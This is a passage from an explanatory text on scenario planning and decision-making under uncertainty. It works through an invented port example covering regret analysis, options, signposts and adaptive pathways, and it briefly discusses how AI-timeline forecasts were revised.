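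The authors' forecasts changed more than the grades did. During 2025 their dates drifted later, towards those of FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that had worked on the project and was more cautious from the start. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. By that measure, reality was five months ahead of the story. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

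Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4 per cent. On this measure, the old story was closer to events than the newer model. That doesn't show that stories forecast better than models. METR's estimate is uncertain (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and the team grades its own work and changed the list of predictions between February and August. A single figure for pace also assumes that events follow the story's sequence, only faster or slower, so it can't capture a departure from that sequence, such as China not taking a step the story predicted. A vaguer story would have allowed none of these comparisons.

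The team's next long scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is labelled more clearly. It describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040 and states at the outset that this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

### Correcting the judgement

Before reading the scenarios, each member of the port's board can privately write down how likely it is that the largest ships will go elsewhere within ten years. After reading scenario B, the members estimate again. Someone whose estimate has risen from 30 to 50 per cent should be able to name what they learned, such as the advantage of the rival's railway. If they can't, their first estimate was probably better.

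Splitting a judgement into components exposes inconsistencies more reliably than it corrects them. In an experiment in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), people judged how likely a decision-maker was to act. They then judged two components of that likelihood, which were how likely she thought she was to succeed and the lowest chance of success at which she would act. About 70 per cent of the judgements were consistent, but nearly 64 per cent of the participants contradicted themselves at least once. Given the chance to revise, 30 per cent of them did. In this group, 12.8 per cent of the inconsistent judgements became consistent, and 3.5 per cent of the consistent ones became inconsistent.

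The board should then list other routes to the same outcome. An opposing scenario is no substitute for this list, because the review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that seeing one made forecasters more confident in their initial predictions. The list can be short and plain, but it needs a line for routes nobody has thought of. One member, who first put the chance of losing the ships at 30 per cent, might write the following.

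| Route by which the ships leave | Judged separately | Fitted to the first total |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's new terminal, as in B | 25% | 12% |
| An existing rival port dredges first | 15% | 7% |
| Carriers merge and drop a port from their route | 10% | 5% |
| Any other route | 10% | 6% |
| **Total** | **60%** | **30%** |

The separate judgements add up to twice the first estimate, as support theory predicts. The member should not just go back to 30 per cent, because the list may have included a danger that was overlooked at first. It is fairer to list the ways the ships could stay as well, such as the rival failing to get approval or carriers ordering smaller ships. The member then adjusts the estimates in both lists until together they add up to 100 per cent.

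The wording of the question matters too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students without statistical training what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave it the higher figure. The share making this error fell to 31 per cent when students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, to 25 per cent when the questions instead asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11 per cent with both changes. Counting people seems to make it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

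The error was harder to correct in the Linda problem. When students had to choose which statement about her to bet on, 56 per cent still chose the feminist bank teller. The error may be similarly hard to correct in a scenario with a memorable central character. The board also has only one port, so it must imagine a hundred cases, whereas the students could think of a hundred real men. It could ask how many of 100 ports facing a rival like this one lose their largest ships within ten years, and in how many of those cases the rival has also built a railway.

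## Finding no-regrets moves and smart bets

Even after these corrections, the port's board will have only rough probabilities for its scenarios. That is enough for many decisions, because some moves are worthwhile in every scenario and others are worthwhile unless a particular scenario is very unlikely. To find these moves, planners list possible moves, estimate what each would be worth in every scenario, sort them by the results, and then look for combinations.

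### Listing and valuing the moves

Planners should list options beyond the proposal the board is already considering. They can often find these by looking at the causes in the scenarios, which might lead them to add selling methanol or improving the port's rail link. They should also list smaller or later versions of each large project, such as securing a site now and building on it only if needed.

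They then compare the result of making each move with the result of not making it in the same scenario. A comparison with today's profits would mislead them, because in B the port loses its largest ships and will probably earn less whatever it does. New software for the container yard can still leave it better off than it would be without the software. This comparison only works if the scenario doesn't already include the move. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios for British policymakers, assumes no intervention by the UK government so that departments can add a policy and see how it performs.

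*Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the aircraft engine maker Rolls-Royce tested investment proposals against scenarios. After issuing five profit warnings in 2014 and 2015, the company wrote three scenarios for 2040 early in 2016. Every proposal then had to explain how each scenario would affect it and what the company should do in response. Management rejected any that didn't, but a proposal did not have to succeed in all three scenarios. The article, some of whose authors helped run the exercise, does not report whether the company's investments did better afterwards.

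The port's planners settle on four moves. The table gives the value of each in millions of euros, in today's money. All the figures are invented.

| Move | A: largest ships call here | B: rival takes them | C: carriers move to methanol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dredge the channel | +70 | −60 | −10 |
| Install new yard software | +12 | +8 | +10 |
| Build a methanol terminal now | −35 | −35 | +55 |
| Buy an option to lease the terminal site | −4 | −4 | +40 |

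The lease option costs €4 million and gives the operator the right to rent the site later. In A and B, the operator lets the option lapse and loses only the fee. In C, it builds the terminal, but the delay costs another €11 million in lost sales. The option is therefore worth €40 million in C, compared with €55 million for building now. This assumes that the operator learns in time which scenario holds.

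### Three kinds of move

The software is a no-regrets move because it is better than no software in every scenario. Dredging and building the terminal now are *big bets* because they bring large gains in one scenario and substantial losses in the others. The lease option is a smart bet because it pays well in scenario C and costs little in A and B.

Managers mostly know these categories from three McKinsey consultants, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie. Their 1997 Harvard Business Review article, *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, divided strategic actions into no-regrets moves, options and big bets according to how their payoffs vary across scenarios. An *option*, in their sense, is usually a modest first investment that a company can later expand or abandon. A shorter version, *Strategy under uncertainty* (2000), gives the example of a telecommunications company in the early 1990s that was considering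 a $1 billion broadband cable network. No market research could establish the demand for interactive television, which did not yet exist. A trial network would have cost far less, and the company would have learned something about demand and been well placed to expand.

Other advisers have kept the three categories and adjusted the middle one. Bain's *A Strategy for Embracing Uncertainty* calls it "options and hedges". Bridgespan (2024), which advises nonprofits, describes it as smaller, more flexible actions that an organisation can test or reverse quickly.

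"Smart bet" has no standard definition. *Chief Executive* magazine refers to "intelligent strategic side bets", and *Scenario Planning 101* describes "a portfolio of side bets" that an organisation holds in case its current strategy does badly. Both are close to what Courtney and colleagues call an option. "Smart bet" is slightly broader than "option", because a small investment can have the same pattern of gains and losses without any second stage. Whether an investment is a smart bet also depends on who makes it. Losing €35 million might ruin a small port operator but be tolerable for a global shipping line, so the same methanol terminal could be a big bet for one and a smart bet for the other.

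Some advisers use "no-regrets" more loosely. McKinsey, for example, applies it to moves that are sound in every scenario "or as many as possible". A move that is sound in four scenarios out of five could still bankrupt the company in the fifth, so a board should ask for the projected figures in each scenario rather than rely on the label.

### How likely scenario C has to be

The methanol moves pay only in C, so the board needs to know how likely C must be to justify them. Let *p* be the probability of C. On average, building the terminal now gains money if

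55*p* − 35(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 35/90, or about 39 per cent.

The lease option gains money on average if

40*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 4/44, or about 9 per cent.

These are the *break-even probabilities* of the two moves compared with doing nothing about methanol. But the operator can also choose between the two moves. If C is 50 per cent likely, for example, building now is worth €10 million on average and the option is worth €18 million. Building now is better only if 55*p* − 35(1 − *p*) is greater than 40*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 31/46, or about 67 per cent. The board should therefore do nothing if it thinks C is less than 9 per cent likely, buy the option if it thinks the probability is between 9 and 67 per cent, and build now if it thinks the probability is higher.

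A director who puts C at 15 per cent and another who puts it at 60 per cent would both buy the option, so they don't have to settle their disagreement. They also don't have to divide the remaining probability between A and B, because each methanol move loses the same amount in both. A vivid story about C that raises a director's estimate from 30 to 50 per cent doesn't change the decision. The board needs to correct its estimates carefully only when they are near 9 or 67 per cent.

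Courtney and colleagues recommend similar reasoning for the most uncertain situations, in which managers cannot quantify the risks of a strategy. Managers can still work out what they would have to believe about the future to justify an investment, then look for early evidence for or against that belief. The port's thresholds apply only if the board wants the best average result. Directors who think a €35 million loss could close the port would want C to be more than 67 per cent likely before they built.

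The threshold for dredging depends on the relative likelihood of B and C, because dredging loses different amounts in each. If C were impossible, dredging would pay on average when the probability of A was above 60/130, or 46 per cent. If B were impossible, the probability of A would only need to be above 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. So to decide on dredging, the board also needs a rough idea of how likely the rival is to take the largest ships.

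The planners must also consider a fourth future, in which the rival opens its terminal and the fuel rule comes into force. They left it out when the only question was dredging, but the smaller ships that still call at the port in this future might buy methanol. Suppose that a terminal built now would lose €15 million in this future, and that an operator with the lease option would let the option lapse. The option would still lose €4 million everywhere except in C, so its threshold would stay at 9 per cent. Both thresholds for building now would fall, by amounts that depend on how likely the fourth future is.

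### Combining moves

Together, the software and the lease option are worth €8 million in A, €4 million in B and €50 million in C. The operator would do better in A and B with the software alone, so the package is not a no-regrets move, even though it makes money in every scenario. The option is still worth buying only if C is more than 9 per cent likely. If the board judged only packages, a manager could get a poor project approved by attaching it to a good one. The software does, however, earn enough in every scenario to cover the option's fee, which matters if the operator is short of cash.

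The planners can add the figures for the software and the option because neither affects the other, but dredging and methanol do interact. In C, large ships refuel elsewhere. If selling methanol brought them all back, the deeper channel could earn as much as in A, and dredging would gain €70 million instead of losing €10 million. An operator with the lease option would then lose money on dredging only in B. Dredging would be profitable on average as long as the probability of B was below 54 per cent (70/130), and the board could concentrate on what the rival will do. Planners can find such a combination only if the scenario includes the reason the ships leave. If C gave only the €80 million income from dredging, they would have no reason to connect the channel with the fuel.

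Companies also use options to limit the damage from a big bet. Courtney and colleagues describe how Microsoft tried in the 1990s to make its own closed network, MSN, the main place for online commerce. Its engineers had skills they could apply to other products, and its managers watched how many subscribers MSN and the internet were gaining. When it became clear the open internet would win, the company rebuilt MSN around it.

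### Regret

"No-regrets" sounds like a term from decision theory, where *regret* has an exact meaning. The regret of a move in a given scenario is the value of the best available move in that scenario minus the value of the move chosen. If V(m, s) is the value of move *m* in scenario *s*, then

regret(m, s) = (highest V available in s) − V(m, s).

Under the *minimax regret* rule, planners choose the move whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces the rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Infrastructure planners often call it "least worst regret", and *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) reports that it is widely used in practice.

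Suppose the port's operator has the money and staff for only one of the moves. The regrets, in millions of euros, are as follows.

| Move | A | B | C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dredge the channel | 0 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Install new yard software | 58 | 0 | 45 | **58** |
| Build a methanol terminal now | 105 | 43 | 0 | 105 |
| Buy the lease option | 74 | 12 | 15 | 74 |
| Do nothing | 70 | 8 | 55 | 70 |

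The software is the best choice under the rule, but the operator could still regret it considerably. In A, the software earns the operator €12 million, while dredging would have earned €70 million. The software is a "no-regrets" move only when compared with going without it. If buying it rules out a better project, a manager may well regret the purchase. Shell's planners were closer to the technical meaning of regret when they used their phantom scenarios to estimate how much the company would regret preparing for a disruption that came late.

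Anderson and Zachary explain that public bodies like minimax regret because it needs no probabilities and gives officials a clear procedure to point to if a firm accuses them of favouritism. It also handles disastrous scenarios better than the older *minimax cost* rule, under which planners choose the move with the lowest cost in its worst scenario. If one scenario is terrible whatever the planners do, the older rule can lead them to choose a move that helps slightly in that scenario and does badly in all the others. Regret excludes the unavoidable part of the cost. The improvement may be modest. In a test with two scenarios, three possible decisions and random costs between 0 and 1, the average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax cost.

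A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a contractor offers the port an even deeper channel, worth €85 million in A but losing €100 million in B and €40 million in C. Its largest regret is 108, so the operator would not choose it. But it raises the best result in A from 70 to 85, which raises the software's regret there to 73. Ordinary dredging still has a largest regret of 68, so the operator would now choose that. A contractor who wanted the ordinary dredging job could therefore win it by also proposing the deeper channel. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can game decisions in this way when planners choose among their projects. Comparing moves by average value avoids this problem, because a move's average doesn't depend on the other options.

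### What one more scenario can change

No-regrets moves have a related weakness, because whether a move qualifies depends on which scenarios the planners happened to write. Suppose someone on the port's staff points out that the customs authority may require every port to use a national software system. The operator would then have to scrap its own new software and lose €6 million. Once the planners add this scenario, the software is no longer a no-regrets move.

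It may still be a good purchase. Even if it earned only €8 million in every other scenario, it would pay on average unless the national system was more than 8/14, or 57 per cent, likely. The software is now a smart bet, although it has not changed. A team that wants to call its favourite project a no-regrets move can do the reverse and leave out the scenario in which the project fails. Before accepting the label, a board should ask what would make it regret the move, and add that scenario if it is plausible.

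Anderson and Zachary reach the same conclusion about minimax regret. Planners adopt the rule to avoid choosing arbitrary probabilities, but often end up making a "similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios". When the decision is how much of something to build, very few scenarios determine the answer. If the port were choosing only the depth of its channel, at most two scenarios would determine it, however many the planners had written. If one of those two were an extreme case that someone added late in a workshop, it could decide the depth.

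### Running a plan through thousands of futures

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making*, a method that makes planners less dependent on a hand-picked set of scenarios. Analysts build a computer model of how a plan would perform, run it with thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, and record the runs in which the plan misses its goal. Then they search for a few conditions that most of the failures share and most of the successes lack, and describe these conditions as a scenario. David Groves and Lempert proposed this way of finding scenarios in 2007, and Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed it in 2010 under the name *scenario discovery*.

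Suppose the port's analysts test dredging in 5,000 futures, varying the rival's opening date, the depth of its berth, trade growth, fuel rules and other factors, and dredging loses money in 2,000 of them. The program finds 1,750 futures in which the rival's berth is at least 16 metres deep and opens before 2034. Dredging loses money in 1,575 of these. The *density* of the two conditions, the share of futures meeting them in which dredging loses money, is 90 per cent. Their *coverage*, the share of all money-losing futures that meet them, is 79 per cent. The program finds these conditions, which are close to scenario B, without anyone having to think of B first.

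The same measures help analysts decide how much detail the scenario needs. If they drop the condition about depth, the opening date alone might define a scenario of 2,500 futures, 1,800 of them failures. Coverage would rise to 90 per cent, but density would fall to 72 per cent because the scenario would include many futures in which dredging works. If they instead add a condition that a pension fund pays for the terminal, coverage might halve while density stayed at 90 per cent. They should leave that condition out, because it would narrow the scenario without making it better at predicting failure.

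The analysts chose which futures to run, so the 2,000 failures do not mean that dredging has a 40 per cent chance of losing money. The analysts still have to judge whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to matter, and they can use a threshold to do so, as the board did for the lease.

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, used the method to examine whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its container terminals against extreme floods the next time it upgraded them. The port has twenty of these terminals, whose edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level. High-voltage cables run beneath them at 2.8 metres. For a future with very high emissions, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.52 to 0.98 metres, with roughly a one-third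 chance that the rise would fall outside that range. Even at the top of the range, the cables would still be about 1.8 metres above mean sea level, so whether they flood also depends on how high storms push the water.

Scientists understood some of these factors well enough to give them probabilities but disagreed about others, such as how fast the polar ice sheets could break up. Sriver and colleagues used probabilities for the first group and ran their cost-benefit model across many values of the second. They looked for the conditions in which strengthening the terminals would pay, then worked out how probable those conditions would have to be to justify the expense. They turned to the disputed science last, to judge whether it supported a probability that high.

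For comparison, the study also included a conventional analysis that gave every factor a probability from the start. The two methods led to similar recommendations for the simplified sea-level projections tested, so robust decision making did not find a better investment. However, it lets people with different expectations about the ice sheets see whether their disagreement affects the decision. If analysts are unsure which group a factor belongs to, they should treat it as disputed. At worst this means more computing, whereas false confidence can produce a plan that fails in a future nobody tested. The study used data and comments from the port's staff, but it was an idealised example, not a record of what the port decided.

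The method can only vary what is in the model. British energy planners in the early 1980s left the privatisation of gas and electricity out of their scenario exercises, so running their models a million times would not have produced a future that included it. Planners without a suitable model can still follow the same order of work by starting with the plan, asking what would make it fail, and writing scenarios about the most plausible answers.

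### Bland moves, costly options and compromises

Lists of no-regrets moves are often dull. Bain's examples include ongoing cost management, which a company would do without scenarios. Courtney and colleagues observe that managers who feel paralysed by uncertainty often retreat into cost-cutting and quality programmes, which are valuable but no substitute for a strategy. The port's software may also be a move that didn't need scenarios, if the board would have approved it a year earlier.

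Scenarios can change the size or timing of a no-regrets move. Bain describes a plastics company with an unusual recycling technology that was just starting to attract customers. Investing in recycling made sense in all of the company's scenarios, including one in which oil became scarce and regulators turned against plastic packaging. The company therefore decided to expand the technology faster. Bain does not name the company or say how the investment turned out. Courtney and colleagues say that even building new capacity or entering a new market can be a no-regrets move.

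Planners often make the opposite mistake with options, recommending them as if flexibility cost nothing. Before the fee for the port's lease, the right to build is worth €44 million in C and nothing in the other scenarios, so the break-even probability of C is the fee divided by €44 million. If the landowner has also heard about the fuel rule and asks for €10 million instead of €4 million, that probability rises from 9 to 23 per cent. Many options together can also amount to a big bet. Ten like this one, at €4 million each, would cost €40 million, more than the port would lose on an unwanted terminal.

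The operator may also recognise C too late to use the option. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of recognising C in time, C has to be 18 per cent likely before the fee is worth paying. Recognising it depends on choosing the right signposts. Waiting also gives competitors time to act. If the rival signed up the methanol suppliers first and cut the option's value in C to €12 million, the threshold would be 25 per cent. Courtney and colleagues make a similar point about consumer-goods companies that formed small alliances in emerging markets. It was often hard to tell whether the alliances would reserve the right to play there or "just reserve the right to lose".

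Flexibility can also weaken a plan. When Frederick Smith founded FedEx, he could have kept it more flexible by leasing standard cargo planes, rather than buying and refitting small ones, and by paying other firms to collect and deliver parcels. But the larger standard planes would have brought the company under restrictive federal regulation, and contractors would have weakened the door-to-door service it was selling. Smith committed himself almost completely, and the company came close to bankruptcy in its first two years before it transformed the industry. The case shows that a cheaper, more cautious version of a plan may not achieve the same thing, but it is poor evidence that big bets usually succeed, because FedEx is famous only because it survived.

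A compromise can be worse than both of the plans it combines. The port's board might dredge to half the planned depth for €50 million. The largest ships still couldn't enter, so the operator would get little extra income even in A, and the channel would lose money in all three scenarios. The lease option is also a small commitment, but the operator can turn it into a full terminal if C happens. A half-depth channel would be comparable only if it were a useful first stage, for example if the dredgers could finish the job later at little extra cost.

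McKinsey's remedy for indecision is to base the plan on the most likely scenario and prepare contingencies for the others. Bain describes an industrial equipment company that instead put substantial money into all three of its plans for entering a new market, although it favoured one. One plan relied on acquisitions and another on the company's own growth. Funding all three protects the company if conditions change, but only if each plan gets enough money to work; otherwise the company would be in the same position as the port with its half-depth channel.

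## Choosing signposts and acting on them

The port's lease option pays off only if the operator recognises scenario C in time to build the methanol terminal. Its planners therefore choose *signposts*, observable events or measures that show which scenario is becoming more likely. For each signpost, they set a *trigger*, the value at which the operator takes an action it has already prepared.

A good signpost is something the staff can observe, is much more likely in one scenario than in the others, and appears early enough to act on. A named person watches for it and knows what to do when it appears. Most possible signposts fail at least one of these tests, as some examples for C show.

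| Candidate | Can staff observe it? | Much likelier in C? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional trade grows by 3% a year | Yes | No, it grows at this rate in A, B and C | Yes |
| Shipping executives praise methanol | Yes, but it is hard to count | Only slightly, since praise costs nothing | Yes |
| Carriers order methanol-fuelled ships | Yes, in shipyards' order books | Yes | Yes, three years before delivery |
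| Large ships start buying methanol at another port | Yes | Yes | No, the calls have already moved |

Only the orders pass, and the planners still have to turn them into a trigger, such as twenty methanol ships ordered by the port's regular carriers before the end of 2029. They could ask the commercial director to check the order books every quarter and to put the lease on the agenda of the next board meeting once the orders reach twenty.

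### Assumption-Based Planning

Signposts became a formal step in planning at RAND, where researchers were helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) starts with an existing plan instead of a set of scenarios. Planners list the assumptions behind the plan and pick out the important ones that plausible events could overturn. Dewar's later book of the same title calls an assumption *load-bearing* if the plan's success depends heavily on it.

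For each load-bearing assumption that could fail, the planners look for a signpost and two kinds of action. A *shaping action* is meant to keep the assumption true, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar illustrates the difference with someone who has to drive an unreliable car to a romantic dinner. Getting the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

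The port's dredging plan assumes that the largest ships will call there. A suitable signpost would be the rival signing a construction contract for its terminal. As a shaping action, the operator could offer carriers lower fees in return for ten-year contracts. As a hedging action, it could pay the dredging company for the right to stop work halfway. Shaping and hedging can conflict. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may invite the attack that standing firm would prevent. If carriers hear that the operator is preparing to lose them, they may be more inclined to leave.

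Dewar and colleagues think the hardest requirement for a signpost is that it be unambiguous. In one of their scenarios for the Army, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not establish the change, and even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. Signposts for new weapons were clearer, because armies have to demonstrate and field the weapons. They also prefer signposts that are hard to fake. A rival port might announce a terminal just to discourage this port from dredging, but it is unlikely to sign a construction contract for that purpose.

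Some actions must start before a signpost appears. Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be enough warning to complete the action once the signpost appears. If so, the organisation can wait. If there will be no warning, it can wait if it could act quickly after the assumption failed. Otherwise it should consider acting now. Suppose permits and construction for the methanol terminal take five years, while ship orders give three years' warning. The operator could apply for the permits now and delay construction until the orders appear.

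Specific scenarios make signposts easier to find. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from Peter Schwartz, the former Shell planner. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, which would be profitable only if gas prices held up. An informal agreement among European countries limited the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their market. In a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", the Soviet Union restructured its economy, opened to the West and sold more gas there. The planners asked who might lead such a change and identified several people, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. A planner who had only noted that relations with Moscow might improve would not have known to watch for that appointment. Shell had meanwhile hedged by making an extra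 effort to cut the cost of the platform, which did not depend on any signpost. But this account was written by a participant after the event, and it omits how many of the people on Shell's list never became important.

Evidence for the method as a whole is similarly thin. Dewar concedes that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count. He describes a manufacturer that assumed in its plans in late 2000 that the economic boom would continue. Its head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market turned down before the company had finished.

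### What the port can learn from ship orders

The port's planners can calculate how much a signpost is worth before they rely on it. Suppose they assign A, B and C a probability of one third each.

Trade growth cannot change these probabilities. If growth reaches 3 per cent with a probability of 0.9 in every scenario, then the probability of C after the planners observe it is

(1/3 × 0.9) / (1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.9) = 1/3.

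Any other figure would give the same result as 0.9, as long as it was the same in all three scenarios. No amount of measuring trade would help the operator decide whether to build a methanol terminal.

By contrast, the planners estimate that carriers' orders will reach the trigger with a probability of 0.8 in C and 0.2 in A or B, where some carriers might order methanol ships to please their customers. Multiplying these figures by the scenarios' probabilities gives four possible results.

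| | C | A or B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders reach the trigger | 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267 | 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133 | 0.400 |
| They do not | 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.067 | 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.533 | 0.600 |

The probability of C rises from one third to two thirds (0.267/0.400) if the orders appear, and falls to 11 per cent (0.067/0.600) if they don't.

The board then has to decide whether to exercise the lease. By this time it has already spent the €4 million fee, so the fee doesn't affect the choice. Building the terminal adds €44 million in C and loses €35 million otherwise. If *p* is now the probability of C, building is worthwhile on average when

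44*p* − 35(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 35/79, or about 44 per cent.

The probability is two thirds if the orders appear, which is above this threshold, and 11 per cent if they don't, which is below it. The operator should therefore build if the orders appear and otherwise let the lease lapse. A signpost that could not move the probability across the threshold would be useless for this decision.

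The board can now compare its choices from the start, using the values in the port's payoff table.

- Building the terminal now is worth 1/3 × 55 − 2/3 × 35, or −€5 million.
- With the lease and this signpost, the operator builds 40 per cent of the time and gains 2/3 × 44 − 1/3 × 35, or €17.7 million, on average when it does. The lease is therefore worth 0.4 × 17.7 − 4, or about +€3.1 million.
- With perfect information, the operator would build in C and never otherwise. The lease would be worth 1/3 × 44 − 4, or about +€10.7 million.

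The purchase is modestly worthwhile only because of the signpost. Without one, the operator would never exercise the lease at a probability of one third, and would lose the €4 million fee.

The gap of €7.6 million between this signpost and perfect information comes from two kinds of mistake. A false alarm, in which orders appear but C does not follow, has a probability of 0.133 and costs €35 million, for an expected cost of €4.7 million. A missed warning has a probability of 0.067 and forgoes €44 million, for an expected loss of €2.9 million. The planners should therefore look first for a way to rule out false alarms, for example by counting only ships that carriers plan to use on routes through the region.

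A more reliable signpost can be worth less if it comes later. Suppose the operator waits until large ships are buying methanol at another port, which would leave no doubt about C. If a terminal built that late would add only €10 million, the lease would be worth 1/3 × 10 − 4, or −€0.7 million. The early signpost is better, even though a third of its alarms are false.

The signpost's errors also narrow the range of probabilities over which the lease is the best choice. When the operator was sure to recognise C in time, the lease was best if C was between 9 and 67 per cent likely. With the ship orders as the signpost, it is best only if C is between 26 and 50 per cent likely. The director who puts C at 15 per cent should now do nothing about methanol, and the one who puts it at 60 per cent should build at once. They can no longer agree on the lease, so they have to settle their disagreement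 or find a better signpost.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

The port has one decision to make after its signpost appears, but a city that protects itself from the sea has to make a long series of them. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues published a method for planning such a series, which they called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each action, planners work out the condition under which it would stop meeting its goal. For instance, a sea wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. The planners then map which actions could follow, and which earlier choices would rule some of them out.

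The method defines the condition without fixing its date. The sea might reach 50 centimetres in 2060 in one scenario and 2090 in another, but the wall fails at the same level in both. Planners therefore need to quantify the condition precisely, but can leave the date open until monitoring narrows it down. They also need to know how long the next action will take, because they must start it that many years before the condition arrives.

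England's Environment Agency has planned London's tidal defences in this way since 2012. According to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan assumes a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. The agency keeps the planned heights of the defences fixed and changes the dates by which it needs them. It reviews its indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

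One of the plan's main triggers concerns the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The agency closes the gates when a high tide could spill over the river walls upstream. As the sea rises, the agency has to close them more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and makes the barrier less reliable. It has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. If it raises the walls upstream, it can let higher tides through and stay below the limit for longer. Eventually it will have to upgrade or replace the barrier.

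In the winter of 2013–14 the agency closed the barrier more than 50 times, and London's mayor, Boris Johnson, and others wondered whether the plan was still adequate. But Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) reports that of the 43 closures up to 18 February, 38 were to relieve river flooding after exceptional rain and five were for tides. The agency's limit is an average over several years, so one wet winter did not trigger it. A trigger of 50 closures in any single year would have caused a false alarm.

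Other indicators are hard to read for different reasons. The agency's monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that river flows were increasing, but that they vary too much from year to year for anyone to tell whether the increase will last. The sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018 and by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, a clear acceleration. Yet at that recent rate it would rise by only about 30 centimetres between 2018 and 2100. A rise of either 90 centimetres or 2.7 metres would require the sea to rise much faster later, so the measurements so far do little to distinguish between the two.

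The agency has nevertheless moved several dates. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, so sea level gave no reason to change the barrier's replacement date. Barrier closures are a less obvious signpost than sea level but are more closely tied to wear on the barrier. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates future closures from sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and the accuracy of flood forecasts. Its results helped persuade the agency to set the first deadline for raising London's walls 15 years earlier.

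| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 | – |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 | – |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier in place | 2070 | 2070 | 2050–2060 |

The last column comes from a Financial Times report, as relayed by The Greenwich Wire (2026). According to that report, senior officials at the agency have told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expect closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

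These figures suggest that the plan's decision date is now too late. A decision in 2040 and 30 years of building would produce a barrier in 2070, the old deadline. To have one by 2050 or 2060, the government would have to decide between 2020 and 2030. Closures would also reach the limit 15 years before the agency is due to finish raising the walls. The next full update of the plan will come in about 2033 if the agency keeps to its ten-year cycle, but the agency told the Financial Times that it was already assessing options for the barrier. The monitoring detected the problem decades before the barrier is likely to fail, but 25 years of warning is too little for a project that takes 30.

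### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

London can measure its closures directly, but many scenarios depend on developments that can't be measured that way, such as whether two governments are becoming more hostile. Philip Tetlock had earlier studied how scenarios distort experts' forecasts. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), he and the strategy researcher J. Peter Scoblic proposed a way to use scenarios and forecasts together. For each scenario, planners ask what would happen in the next few months or years if the world were heading towards it. They turn the answers into a cluster of precise questions, and a group of forecasters estimates the probability of each event. One question isn't enough to tell which scenario is coming, but if the probabilities across a cluster rise together, that scenario deserves more attention.

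For scenario C, the port could ask whether its carriers will order twenty methanol ships by the end of 2029, whether the regulator will publish a draft fuel rule by next June, and whether a large supplier will sign a contract to deliver methanol in the region. Each question needs a date and a source that will settle it, so the planners have to make the scenario specific enough to provide both.

The operator can get an earlier warning from forecasts than from events. The planners' figures imply a 40 per cent chance that the ship orders will appear. Suppose forecasters raise it to 70 per cent. C has a probability of two thirds if the orders appear and one ninth if they don't, so its overall probability becomes 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/9, or 50 per cent. This assumes that whatever changed the forecasters' minds affects C only through the orders. The result is above the 44 per cent at which building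 pays. Even so, if the lease still has time to run, the operator would do better to wait for the orders and use the warning to prepare the permits.

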